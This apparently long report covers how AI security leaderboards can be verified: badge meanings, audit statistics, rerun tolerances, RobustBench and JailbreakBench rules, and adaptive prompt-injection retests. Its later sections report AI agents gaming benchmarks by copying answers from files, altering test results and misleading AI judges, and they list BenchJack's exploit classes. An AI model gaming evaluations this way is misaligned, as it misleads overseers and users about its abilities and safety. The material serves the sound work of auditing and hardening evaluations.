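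The lab couldn't use this program yet, because none of the four benchmarks it handles concerns security. They test general knowledge, science and mathematics. The lab would have to register its attack set as a new benchmark and ask Hugging Face to approve it. The lab would probably also have to report the share of attacks that the model resisted (96%), because the documented benchmark settings include no option to rank lower scores first.

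A bigger obstacle for most of the models in the previous section is that Hugging Face stores each score in the model's own repository, and closed models generally have no repository there. The coalition's program leaves out any model it can't match to a repository. Hugging Face's leaderboards may therefore become useful for comparing the security of open-weight models, but they can't currently hold FAR.AI's results for Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

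### What the badges confirm

If anyone other than the model's owner submits a score, Hugging Face shows it with a "community" badge while the submission is open. A "source" badge links to logs or another outside source, and a "leaderboard" badge links to the benchmark. The "verified" badge requires a token from a run on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect AI, a testing program from the UK AI Security Institute.

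Hugging Face has described this badge in three ways that don't all mean the same thing. The current documentation calls the token proof of an "auditable evaluation". The launch announcement, *Community Evals* (2026), claims that verified badges "prove that the results can be reproduced". *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data*, a guide for programmers, defines the corresponding field as whether somebody has "independently verified" the result.

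The first description fits the evidence best. A valid token makes it hard to invent a score, because the score has to come from a run on machines the submitter doesn't own. It also gives the host a record to inspect if someone doubts the score. But one run can't show that a second would reproduce the result, and the check isn't independent in the usual sense if the model's developer chose the settings and started the job.

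A run on the host's machines could still leave several other problems undetected. The lab might have run the test five times and submitted the best result. The judge might have missed successful attacks. If the testing program called the model over the internet, Hugging Face's machines would have handled the questions and replies while the model ran somewhere else, so nobody could tell from the token alone which model answered.

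An earlier version of the token supported the stronger claim that Hugging Face's own automatic evaluator had produced the scores, according to *Add verifyToken field to verify evaluation results*, an automated message from Hugging Face to a model's owner. Readers who remember that system might assume that the company still runs every test behind a verified badge.

The Evaluation Cards checkmark confirms only whose account sent the result. An outsider could run the test on Hugging Face's machines, submit the result from a personal account, and earn Hugging Face's badge but not the checkmark. Since contributors can now send one result to both sites, the same score may appear as "verified" on one and not on the other, even if neither site has made a mistake.

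### Who can remove a disputed result

If the model's developer disputes the lab's 4%, Hugging Face's current rules allow the developer to close the lab's submission, which removes the score from the model's page. Hugging Face also said in its launch announcement that model authors could hide results.

The people who maintain a benchmark can also hide a model from their leaderboard, for example because they doubt its reported scores. This hides the model's results on every task in that benchmark, including undisputed ones. The leaderboard then ranks only the remaining models, and the hidden model's own page stops showing those results to the public.

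A missing score may still leave some trace. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* points out that the site keeps a version history and lets people discuss a score in the thread where somebody proposed it. But a buyer looking at the leaderboard would search for that trace only if they already suspected that something was missing.

This arrangement protects developers from mistaken or malicious submissions, which matters when anyone can post a score. For security results, it also gives the most control to the developer, who has the most to lose from a bad score. Leaderboard operators could avoid this by leaving a disputed score in place with a label and letting the developer add a reply.

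Every Eval Ever, by Batzner and colleagues, treats accepted records as permanent. A contributor who finds a mistake submits a corrected record, and the old one stays with a pointer to its replacement. Maintainers can mark a record as disputed or retracted, but they don't delete it or decide which of two valid tests was right. In one worked example, an agent's developers complain that a leaderboard used an outdated testing program. The maintainers keep the original result, link it to the complaint and invite the developers to submit a new result.

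No real dispute had tested these rules when Batzner and colleagues described them in June 2026. The rules also depend on people noticing the labels. Someone who downloads the whole collection and averages the scores could easily include retracted ones.

### The June 2026 audit

*Evaluation Cards* examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, drawn from Every Eval Ever. Three of its figures are easy to confuse because they use different denominators.

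| Finding | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one minimal reproducibility field is missing | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 96.5% (48,698) |
| Only one party reported a result | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark | 98.2% |
| Scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range | 181 metric groups with scores from several organisations | 51.9% (94) |

The first finding is based on a low standard. An ordinary test has to report only the temperature and the maximum length of a reply. Tests of agents also have to report the testing program, the plan it followed and the limits on the run. Every agent result lacked the plan and the limits. A security result could include all these fields and still omit the safeguards, the attempt budget and the attack set's version.

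Some of the missing settings may appear in the original publications. Much of the data came from programs that collect scores from papers and leaderboards, often without the accompanying details. So 96.5% of the records are incomplete, but that doesn't mean 96.5% of the results are impossible to reproduce.

Developers left out more information than outsiders did in a more direct comparison. The team found 180 cases with results from both the developer and somebody else for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic reproducibility fields on average, and the developers' contained none.

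The third finding covers a very small part of the collection. Among the pairs with more than one reporting party, 7.2% had diverging scores on at least one metric. Scores diverged in 51.9% of the 181 groups where the team could compare organisations' scores on the same metric. Neither figure is evidence that half of all published results are wrong.

Some differences may also come from matching the wrong records. The software that matches names was right for 98.3% of a sample of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of metrics. It can create a false disagreement by treating two different tests as one, or hide that several parties reported the same test by treating it as two. In one flagged case, one organisation reported a score of 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different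 models.

The 5% threshold suits security results poorly because it ignores the number of samples and how close the scores are to zero. If attacks on a model succeeded 0.5% of the time in one test and 5% in another, the second rate would be ten times the first, but the gap of 4.5 percentage points would not be flagged. Two tests with only 50 attacks each could find 2 and 5 successes by chance, and the threshold would flag that 6-point gap.

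In the audit, the developer was the only source for 0.8% of safety benchmark results, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones. Outsiders evidently report on safety more often, at least within this collection.

That doesn't mean outsiders have checked nearly all security claims. A result with one independent source and no second test counts as a success on this measure. The safety category also includes hacking exercises such as CyBench, which test how well a model can attack other systems rather than resist attack. The collection is also incomplete, so it may omit security scores that appear only in a developer's own report.

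### Four ways to check a result

An operator can check the source, review the logs, rerun the test, or ask for a run on hardware that can prove what it executed. The costs below are relative because they depend heavily on the test.

| Check | Cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source check | Minutes | Impersonation, copying errors | A badly run or invented test |
| Log review | Hours or days of reading; few or no new model calls | Judge errors, empty replies, failed connections | Invented logs, runs left out |
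| Operator rerun | The full cost of the test, plus staff time | Invented scores, undisclosed settings, changes to the model | Weak attacks, a judge that repeats its mistakes |
| Attested execution | High cost to set up, lower for later runs | A swapped model or attack set, an altered score | Weak attacks, a poor judge, unreported runs |

Log review is usually the best place to start after confirming the source, because reviewers can find serious mistakes without repeating the test. FAR.AI checked its judge this way. Reviewers can also look for signs of cheating, but this requires reading what an agent did more closely. The registry stores a checksum with each log file, so readers can tell if the file later changes, but a checksum can't show that the log was genuine when the lab submitted it.

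Logs are even more useful when someone also reruns the test. Batzner and colleagues reran three older language models on 14 tests from HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, and compared each answer with the official record. On one test the comparison failed because the two runs used different questions. Both runs followed the same instructions, but a change in the data-processing software altered the order of the rows.

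On another test, the official record for a model called Pythia contained only empty replies, each scored zero. The new run produced real replies with low scores. This was an ability test, so the fault made the model look slightly worse than it was. In a security test, an empty reply would normally count as a resisted attack, so a model that returned nothing would get a perfect score.

An operator that runs every test itself can also correct a fault across the whole leaderboard. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face re-evaluated 3,751 submissions in February 2025 after discovering that its scoring program had marked some correct mathematics answers wrong because of their formatting. Some models moved more than 200 places. A registry that held only final scores could not have made this correction.

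The cost of a rerun varies widely. Assuming 1,000 short questions with very short answers, Batzner and colleagues estimate that a typical benchmark costs about $0.96 to run on a mid-priced model and $1.60 on an expensive one, including the judge. Rerunning everything in the registry at those prices would cost roughly $221,000 to $368,000. Security tests can cost far more. FAR.AI's random search cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 alone. An operator with a limited budget could rerun a random sample of the attacks, as long as the submitter can't predict which ones.

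Attested execution is useful when neither side wants to hand over its materials. A developer may refuse to share its model's weights, while an operator may refuse to share its private attacks. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the operator agree on a testing program and record digital fingerprints of the program, the model and the attack set.
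2. The processor loads the program in its protected area and measures its fingerprint. The program then checks the fingerprints of the model and the attacks.
3. After the test, the processor signs a statement containing these fingerprints and the score, using a key that its manufacturer controls or certifies.
4. A reader checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the agreed ones.

Attestation gives stronger evidence than Hugging Face's token about which model and attacks produced a score. With the token, readers have to trust the host, but with attestation they rely instead on the chip's manufacturer and the security of its design. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around such protections, especially with physical access to the machine.

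Attestation also covers only what happened in that run. The developer could run the test ten times and publish the best attested score, unless it had registered its plan in advance or the operator kept a complete list of runs. It could also use a different model in its product from the one it tested. The university lab could use attestation only if the hosting company ran the model on suitable hardware, which the company has little reason to do for a single outside test.

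For most submissions, I expect source checks and log reviews to be enough to decide which results to rerun. Attestation makes more sense for a high-stakes result that an operator can't rerun because they don't have access to the model.

### How close a rerun should come

Suppose the operator sends 500 attacks to the same model and 35 succeed, for a rate of 7% instead of 4%. If the two sets of attacks are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

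√(0.04 × 0.96 / 500 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 500) ≈ 0.0144

or 1.44 percentage points. The gap of 3 points is therefore about 2.1 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A slightly more cautious version of the test gives about 5%, so the result sits right at the conventional cut-off. It justifies a closer look but not an accusation.

The operator should set its tolerance before the rerun so that the outcome doesn't influence it. If the reported rate is 4% and each run has 500 attacks, two standard errors of the difference between the runs is about 2.5 points. A tolerance of that size accepts 8 to 32 successes in the rerun, so 35 would fall just outside it. Using 2,000 attacks in each run would halve the margin.

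If the operator reused the lab's 500 attacks, it should compare the results attack by attack. Only attacks that succeeded in one run and failed in the other help show whether anything changed. If nothing did, attacks should be about as likely to switch from success to failure as from failure to success.

If all 20 of the original attacks worked again and another 15 worked for the first time, all 15 changes were in the same direction, which would happen by chance about 6 times in 100,000. If only 12 of the original 20 worked again, 8 attacks changed from success to failure and 23 changed from failure to success. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time. Both cases have 20 successes in the first run and 35 in the second, but the first case gives much stronger evidence that something changed.

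This paired comparison requires a log of each attack's result and identical prompts in both runs. Many records lack even the sample count needed for the simpler calculation. Across the 31 reporting formats that Batzner and colleagues examined, an average of only 30% of records gave it.

The independent-samples calculation also understates the uncertainty when attacks resemble one another. If the lab made its 500 attacks by rewording 25 basic ideas, and the operator did the same with 25 new ideas, each run would contain much less information than 500 unrelated attacks would. The operator would need to calculate the uncertainty from the 25 ideas rather than the 500 prompts.

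If the rerun clearly differs from the reported result, the model may have changed, the operator may have used another judge, or the lab may have left out a setting. Scoring both sets of replies with the same judge would test, with little extra work, whether the judge explains the difference. If the rerun agrees, it supports the reported 4% for these attacks, but finding out how the model handles stronger attacks takes a different test.

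### When the model changes after the test

The model might have changed under the same name between the lab's test and the operator's rerun. A hosting company can update the software that runs a model, compress the model to save money or add a filter. A developer can also point an existing model name to a newer version. Any of these changes could make the two attack success rates differ even if both were reported accurately.

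Exact model names help, but not every developer provides them. The example names in the registry's instructions include some with a date, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", and some without, such as "gemini-2.5-pro". *Evaluation Cards* groups the dated version under the general name GPT-4o and keeps the date as an extra detail. This makes it easier to find every result for a model, but a reader comparing two scores has to check whether they come from the same version.

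Even a dated model name may not specify which filters were used with the model. If Anthropic changed the filter that screens requests to Claude Fable 5, the model's security score could change while the model and its name stayed the same.

Records often leave out information needed to investigate a result. In Every Eval Ever, the company or service that ran the model is missing or unknown for more than 98% of results. Each record must include its creation date, but the test date is optional. Hugging Face's result files have a field for the test date, but if the submitter leaves it blank, the site uses the submission date. A test run in March could therefore be dated June, even if the model had changed in between.

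A leaderboard operator can download a fixed copy of an open-weight model and run it locally, so that changes by a hosting company don't affect the result. However, the result may then differ from what the company's customers get. For a closed model, the operator has to rely on the developer to keep an old version available.

Operators can also check for changes in the model directly by sending it a small, fixed set of attacks at the start and end of each test, and again every few weeks. The set should include some attacks that work and some that fail, because if every attack already failed, operators couldn't detect that the model had become more secure. They should keep the set private, since otherwise the success rate might fall only because the developer had blocked those particular prompts.

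## Testing a submitted defence with attacks built for it

A rerun can match a published score exactly and still mislead, because a weak attack overstates robustness every time it is run. In 2020, Xiao and colleagues proposed k-Winners-Take-All, a defence for image classifiers that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. They reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, and anyone who repeated their test would presumably have got about the same. Croce and colleagues ran a stronger set of attacks on the model and got 18.50%. When they ran one of those attacks from 30 random starting points instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%.

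A well-known attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because some software versions of the attack are much weaker than others. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, compared different versions of the same attacks and scored each by how close it came to the best result from any attack tested. One library's version of APGD, a common attack on image classifiers, scored 90.9%, and another's scored 26%. Two labs using the second library could agree on a robust accuracy that was far too high.

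### How RobustBench tests a classifier

RobustBench's measure, robust accuracy, can be written as

(1 / *n*) × the number of images *i* for which *f*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*) = *y*ᵢ for every *δ* with ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

Here *n* is the number of images, *f* is the classifier, *x*ᵢ is an image and *y*ᵢ is its correct label. The attacker adds an alteration *δ* to the image, and ‖*δ*‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The limit on that change, *ε*, is 8/255 on the main board, which uses small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights.

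Most of the board's standard attacks follow the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to each pixel would affect the answer. The board therefore has three restrictions on the models it accepts:

- The gradients must not be zero across most inputs.
- The model must always give the same answer to the same image.
- The model must not run an optimisation procedure while it classifies an image.

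Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these rules often make standard attacks fail without making the model much harder to fool. They acknowledge that the rules could bias the leaderboard, because excluded techniques such as randomness can sometimes improve robustness. They prefer a narrower leaderboard with reliable scores, and say they would lift the restrictions if someone developed reliable standard tests for the excluded defences.

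Submitters also need a public paper and must share the model's weights, at least privately. A submitter who has run the standard attacks but hasn't yet shared the weights can get a temporary entry, which the operators mark "unverified" and may later remove.

The standard set, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in order:

1. APGD repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the classifier's error, choosing its own step sizes.
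2. A second version of APGD uses a different measure of error, which stays the same if the network's output scores are all multiplied by a constant.
3. FAB looks for the smallest alteration that produces a particular wrong answer.
4. Square Attack tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. It sees only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. In Croce and colleagues' tutorial, a model correctly labels 46 of 50 images before any attack. The first attack breaks 19 of them and a version of the second breaks one more, which leaves 26 of the 50 correct, or 52%. A simpler attack on the same 50 images leaves 58% correct.

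Square Attack uses less information than the other three attacks in AutoAttack, so it should rarely succeed where they failed. If it still lowers the score by more than 0.2 percentage points, AutoAttack issues a warning that the evaluation may be unreliable, and the leaderboard flags the entry. Croce and colleagues added this warning after Square Attack lowered the k-Winners-Take-All model's score by more than 10 percentage points.

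### How a score comes down

Anyone who finds an attack that gives a lower score can report it through a form in the project's code repository. The board still shows the AutoAttack score but ranks models by their lowest accepted score.

*MeanSparse* (2024) lost its record when it was tested with attacks built for it. The method flattens small variations in the internal signals of a classifier that already resists attacks. Its developers applied it to the leading models on RobustBench and reported a new record of 72.08%, up from 71.07%. A version built on a newer model reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first on the current board.

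Flattening the signals probably also flattened the gradients that the attacks needed. A later evaluation used an attack that calculates gradients using a smoother approximation of the flattening step, while leaving the classifier unchanged. The newer version's score fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model it was meant to improve.

| Entry on the main board | AutoAttack | Best known | Best known for the underlying model | Flagged as unreliable |
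|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, newer version | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% | No |
| MeanSparse, earlier version | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% | No |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% | Yes |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Not applicable | Yes |

The same thing happened on RobustBench's board for CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 image categories. MeanSparse's score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, just below its underlying model's 42.66%. These results remove the evidence that MeanSparse helped. It didn't necessarily make any of these models weaker, because it faced an attack aimed at its own mechanism and the underlying models did not.

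The flag missed MeanSparse, so an unflagged entry may still need an adaptive attack. For Stable Neural ODE, which the board did flag, the evaluators built altered images against the underlying model and then tried them on the defended model. This simple step lowered the defence's score by about 7 points.

Large revisions are rare, however. In April 2026, RobustBench's main board had 99 entries, including one undefended model. Sixteen entries had a best known score below AutoAttack's, but only the four in the table had fallen by more than half a point. The other twelve revisions came from the submitters' own evaluations. *MixedNUTS* (2024), for instance, used a version of AutoAttack strengthened against its own defence, which lowered its score from 70.08% to 69.71%. It would have ranked sixth with either score.

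AutoAttack therefore seems accurate for most models that meet the board's restrictions. But the board doesn't record how hard anyone has tried to break the other 83 entries, and it lists the reliability flag as "unknown" for about a third of all entries.

In April 2026, the newest entries on the RobustBench leaderboard dated from 2024. The top score was 73.71%, up from 66.56% in 2021. Researchers still use RobustBench, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) described it as the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness.

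### Objections to the fixed setting

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that the 8/255 limit lets attackers alter images more than is realistic, because the alterations are so easy to detect. They attacked an undefended network and trained a simple detector to recognise altered images from their frequency patterns. AutoAttack fooled the network on every CIFAR-10 image, but the best version of the detector caught all the altered images. An older attack by Carlini and Wagner also fooled the network every time, and the same detector missed 43% of its altered images.

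They also argue that results on tiny images don't carry over to larger ones. On ImageNet, the detector missed 11% of the images AutoAttack had altered when they were 32 pixels across, and about 4% when they were 64 pixels across.

None of these attacks tried to avoid the detector, which weakens the detection argument. Nasr and colleagues point out that attackers had already fooled a classifier and its detector together in 2017. The detector's near-perfect results therefore come from static tests, and may be as misleading as the defence scores that RobustBench was set up to correct. The point about image size is more convincing.

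Others object that testing against one kind of alteration is too narrow. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leading RobustBench entries against several kinds, and the models' worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower on average.

RobustBench's maintainers reply that adaptive evaluations take a lot of time and "cannot be standardized by definition". An earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to submit attacks, and Croce and colleagues found that too few people did. The maintainers also accept that resisting small pixel changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

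These are good reasons to use a fixed test for comparing ways to train a classifier, but they don't help a buyer who wants to know whether a product would withstand an attack. Researchers seem to have accepted this compromise. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats the criticism about detection but still reports AutoAttack results.

### How JailbreakBench accepts attacks and defences

Text has no obvious equivalent of the 8/255 limit, since an attacker can write almost anything. *JailbreakBench* therefore fixes the harmful requests and the judge. It leaves the choice of attack open because Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) expect different defences to need different attacks.

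To submit an attack, a contributor writes jailbreak prompts for a set of 100 harmful requests and runs them through the project's software, which records each prompt, the model's reply, the judge's verdict and the number of queries. The contributor adds the attack's settings and the access it needed, then sends everything to the project's repository. The project accepts prompts for any model but recommends including two older open-weight models, Vicuna and Llama-2, so that readers can compare attacks.

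The judge, Llama-3-70B, agreed with human experts on 90.7% of 300 examples. It wrongly counted 11.6% of the harmless examples as jailbreaks and missed 5.5% of the real ones. Submitters may not use this judge inside their own attack or defence, since they could then tune their method to exploit the judge's mistakes. The maintainers can check records by hand and flag entries with many false positives.

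Developers submit a defence as code. To catch defences that work by refusing nearly everything, the maintainers test each one with 100 harmless requests on similar topics and flag any that refuses more than 90. This threshold is very lenient. Llama-2 refused more than 60 with no added defence, and a defence that refused 89 would not be flagged.

The rules don't require submitters to attack their own defence. Chao and colleagues tested the first defences only with static attacks, which replayed prompts that had worked on the undefended models. Even among these attacks, success rates varied widely. Against Llama-2 with a filter that blocks unnatural-looking text, three of the four attacks succeeded on at most 1% of requests and the fourth on 73%.

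### What adaptive retests have found

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences with four kinds of attack: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers. Each repeats a cycle of proposing prompts, scoring the results, keeping the best and updating the approach. For each defence, the team chose the kind of attack it thought most likely to work, and it checked the successes by hand to rule out any that had only exploited flaws in the scoring.

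MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a static benchmark, but the evolutionary search succeeded against it 96% of the time. PIGuard, a separate filter, stopped more attacks than the other filters, but the attacks still succeeded 71% of the time.

Knowing how a defence works also helps the attacker. The defence MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's request and treats any repeated tool call as a sign of injected instructions. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% with full information. People did better than the search in a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

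Other retests had similar results, though the size of the effect varies. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues broke all eight of the prompt injection defences they tested in 2025, with success rates above 50%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest static and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. The highest adaptive rate against MetaSecAlign, PIGuard or MELON was 50%, well below the rates Nasr and colleagues reached. The models and attackers differed, so the success rate of one adaptive attack can't be treated as a fixed property of the defence.

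Results also depend on how long the attacker keeps trying. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent up to 500 rounds trying to extract secret information. The strongest defences that relied on the model itself held for between 247 and 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. They would have appeared unbroken in a 200-round test. With a filter on the model's output, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

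Some defences have survived an adaptive attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts an agent's actions from outside the model. The standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and a handmade adaptive attack 2.6%. The adaptive attack can't have been very strong, because an attacker who knows about Progent could use the standard attack and do better. Progent also cut the share of office tasks the agent completed from 56.3% to 28.5%, even though attacks on those tasks never succeeded with or without it.

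In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the problem persisted in newer models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, they had teams of AI agents search for injections. The agents worked in parallel, shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, they had to make the target model call a particular tool unrelated to the user's request. The action was usually harmless, so a model couldn't pass just by recognising danger. A program could check success by comparing the model's call with the intended one.

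The most resistant model withstood the attack in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries, but in only 66% with the full budget. The team had turned off the separate filters that Google uses with its Gemini models, so a finished product might do better. By comparison, attacks saved from Gray Swan's competition had succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models.

### A rule for admission, challenge and downgrade

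A leaderboard for language model defences could combine RobustBench's open challenges with a required attempt to break each new entry:

1. The submitter provides a working copy of the defence or access to a fixed version, a threat model, and the strongest attack they could build against it.
2. The operator runs that attack and a standard set, then measures how well the system still does ordinary tasks. The entry appears with the label "no independent adaptive test".
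3. An independent attacker who knows how the defence works gets a fixed budget, for example 500 rounds of automated attack and 40 hours of human work. The operator then replaces the label with a statement of the effort spent.
4. The board ranks entries by the highest success rate that any valid attack has achieved within a stated number of attempts.
5. Anyone can challenge an entry by sending code and attack records. The operator checks that the attack fits the threat model and reruns it on goals the challenger hasn't seen.
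6. If the success rate is higher by more than chance would explain, the operator changes the score. The submitter has two weeks to point out errors but can't block the change. The old score stays visible, and a repaired defence becomes a new entry.

Under the fourth step, Progent would keep its 4.2%, since a weaker adaptive attack shouldn't improve its score. The limit on attempts also has to cover all the attacks together. If an operator counted a task as broken whenever any of ten attacks worked, each with 15 attempts, the attacker would have had 150 attempts.

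Challengers make mistakes too, so the check in the fifth step is essential. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes a published attack on an image classifier. The attack's code allowed changes of up to 20 times the 8/255 limit. When the attack stayed within the limit, the defence kept some of its robustness.

Well-known entries will attract more challenges, which could push them below entries that nobody has attacked. The operator can reduce this problem by adapting each successful attack to the entries ranked nearby and to any model that the defence builds on. This would have made the comparison between MeanSparse and its underlying models much fairer.

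The submitter should pay a standard fee for the first independent test, because it benefits from the listing, but the operator should choose the attacker. University groups may need a sponsor to cover the fee. The attacker should get a fixed payment plus a bonus for breaking the defence. If the operator paid only for successes, attackers would avoid the entries that looked strongest, whose scores buyers most need checked. Later challengers could work at their own expense and earn a bounty if the operator accepts their result.

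Automation should reduce the work these tests take. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and the researchers proposed such automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defence. They published their code, but the method needs access to the model's weights. Kurakin and colleagues note that most teams keep their adaptive attackers private to prevent misuse. They tried Siren, the only reproducible open-source attacker they knew of, and it rarely succeeded even against older models. An operator would therefore probably have to build and maintain its own attacker.

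FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of its leaderboard because of their cost. An operator could spread that cost by testing the highest-ranked entries first, where static attacks reveal the least, and keeping the "no independent adaptive test" label on the rest until they are tested too.

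## Keeping tests unspoiled and detecting gamed results

Even a strong set of attacks becomes less informative once developers have seen it. A developer can train a model to refuse those prompts, and the attack success rate will fall even if slightly different prompts still work. Submitters can also tamper with a test, and an AI agent may find a way to pass without doing the task.

Most of the evidence about these problems comes from tests of ability, including tests of how well an agent can break into a practice server. Gaming these tests makes an agent look like a better programmer or hacker than it is, while gaming a leaderboard that measures resistance to attack would make a model look safer than it is.

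### Five causes of a misleading score

| Cause | How it shows in scores | How it shows in logs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers that the agent can reach during the test | Scores fall when the operator blocks the internet or deletes the leaked file | The agent searches, downloads or opens a file, then copies the answer |
| Training on the test | The model does better on published tasks than on new ones of the same kind | Often nothing, but sometimes names or comments that the task never mentioned |
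| A fault in the scoring program | Many systems' scores move, up or down, when the operator fixes it | The verdict doesn't match what happened |
| Rule-breaking by the submitter | One entry is far ahead of others that use the same model | Answers, test files or longer time limits are present from the start |
| A loophole the agent finds on its own | Surprising successes on hard tasks, sometimes by several models on the same task | The agent satisfies the scorer without doing the task |

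The causes of gamed results can overlap, since an agent looking for a loophole may find a leaked answer. Operators still need to tell them apart, because a scoring fault requires rescoring every entry, while a submitter who supplied the answers should lose only their own entry.

CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* describes how the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. After Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Blocking a website wouldn't have helped if the models had learned the answers in training.

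Scoring faults can also make systems look worse. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the ranking of the 19 agents (rank correlation 0.958). Gaming is more likely to distort a ranking, because some agents do it much more than others.

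### What the Berkeley audits showed was possible

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reported that they had built an agent to exploit eight well-known benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) says the agent scored 100% on five of them and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving any tasks. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests how well an agent operates a desktop computer.

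The team then automated the search with a tool called BenchJack, described in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). BenchJack analyzes how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, scans it for flaws, then builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit can use only information and actions available to a model in an ordinary run.

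BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its exploits worked on nearly every task in nine of them. The exception, AgentBench, stayed below 90%. The flaws fall into eight classes:

- The agent and the scoring program share an environment.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The scoring program runs code that the agent wrote.
- The agent's output can contain instructions that mislead an AI judge.
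- The scorer accepts loosely matching text.
- The scoring logic has gaps.
- The scorer trusts results that the agent could have altered.
- The agent has more permissions than it needs.

SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed set of programming tasks, runs its tests in the same container as the submitted code, and its scorer accepts the test results. Submitted code can therefore change the results without fixing anything, and human review of the tasks did not prevent this.

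Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, so the total is a poor guide to severity. A flaw that affects every task can do far more damage than dozens that each affect one.

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. The original exploits then almost always failed, but BenchJack searched again and found so many new ones that the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. The two tests differ much as static and adaptive attacks on a model do. After up to three rounds of patching, the share fell below 10% on those four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a test of web browsing, though a better auditor might find exploits that BenchJack did not.

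The other benchmarks needed redesigning, for example because the agent and the scorer ran in the same process. The audits are strong evidence that the benchmarks were insecure, but they don't show that anyone used these exploits to get a published score.

### What auditors found in real runs

Auditors have to read logs to find evidence of actual cheating. DebugML, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, read the logs for the top entry on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard at the end of March 2026. The entry, from a coding agent called ForgeCode, scored 81.8%.

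In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues used a tool that groups similar logs and has an AI agent investigate suspicious groups. This can reveal patterns nobody would notice in a single log. Across 364 runs, they found that the tested agent often referred to an instruction file, and on two tasks the file clearly contained the exact answer the scorer expected. In one run, the tested agent copied the answer from the file and then confirmed it against the same file.

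Stein and colleagues estimated the effect by replacing the result of every run that mentioned the file with that of the next-best entry using the same model. ForgeCode's score fell to 71.7%, which would have put it 14th. But the file could also have contained legitimate advice, and they found exact answers on only two tasks. The 10-point drop is therefore a rough estimate of how much the file helped, and cheating may account for only part of it.

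The same team examined 464 successful runs on Cybench, where agents solve hacking challenges by finding a secret string called a flag. It found cheating in 16 of them (3.4%), involving four models and 13 tasks. That was about four times as many cases as earlier audits had reported.

One of those audits, CAISI's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* by Hamin and Edelman, gives a rate of 0.3% for Cybench. This can't be compared directly with the 3.4% from Stein and colleagues, who counted only successful runs, because CAISI's denominator appears to include failed runs too. The rate among successful runs is more useful for judging a score, because failed runs add nothing to it.

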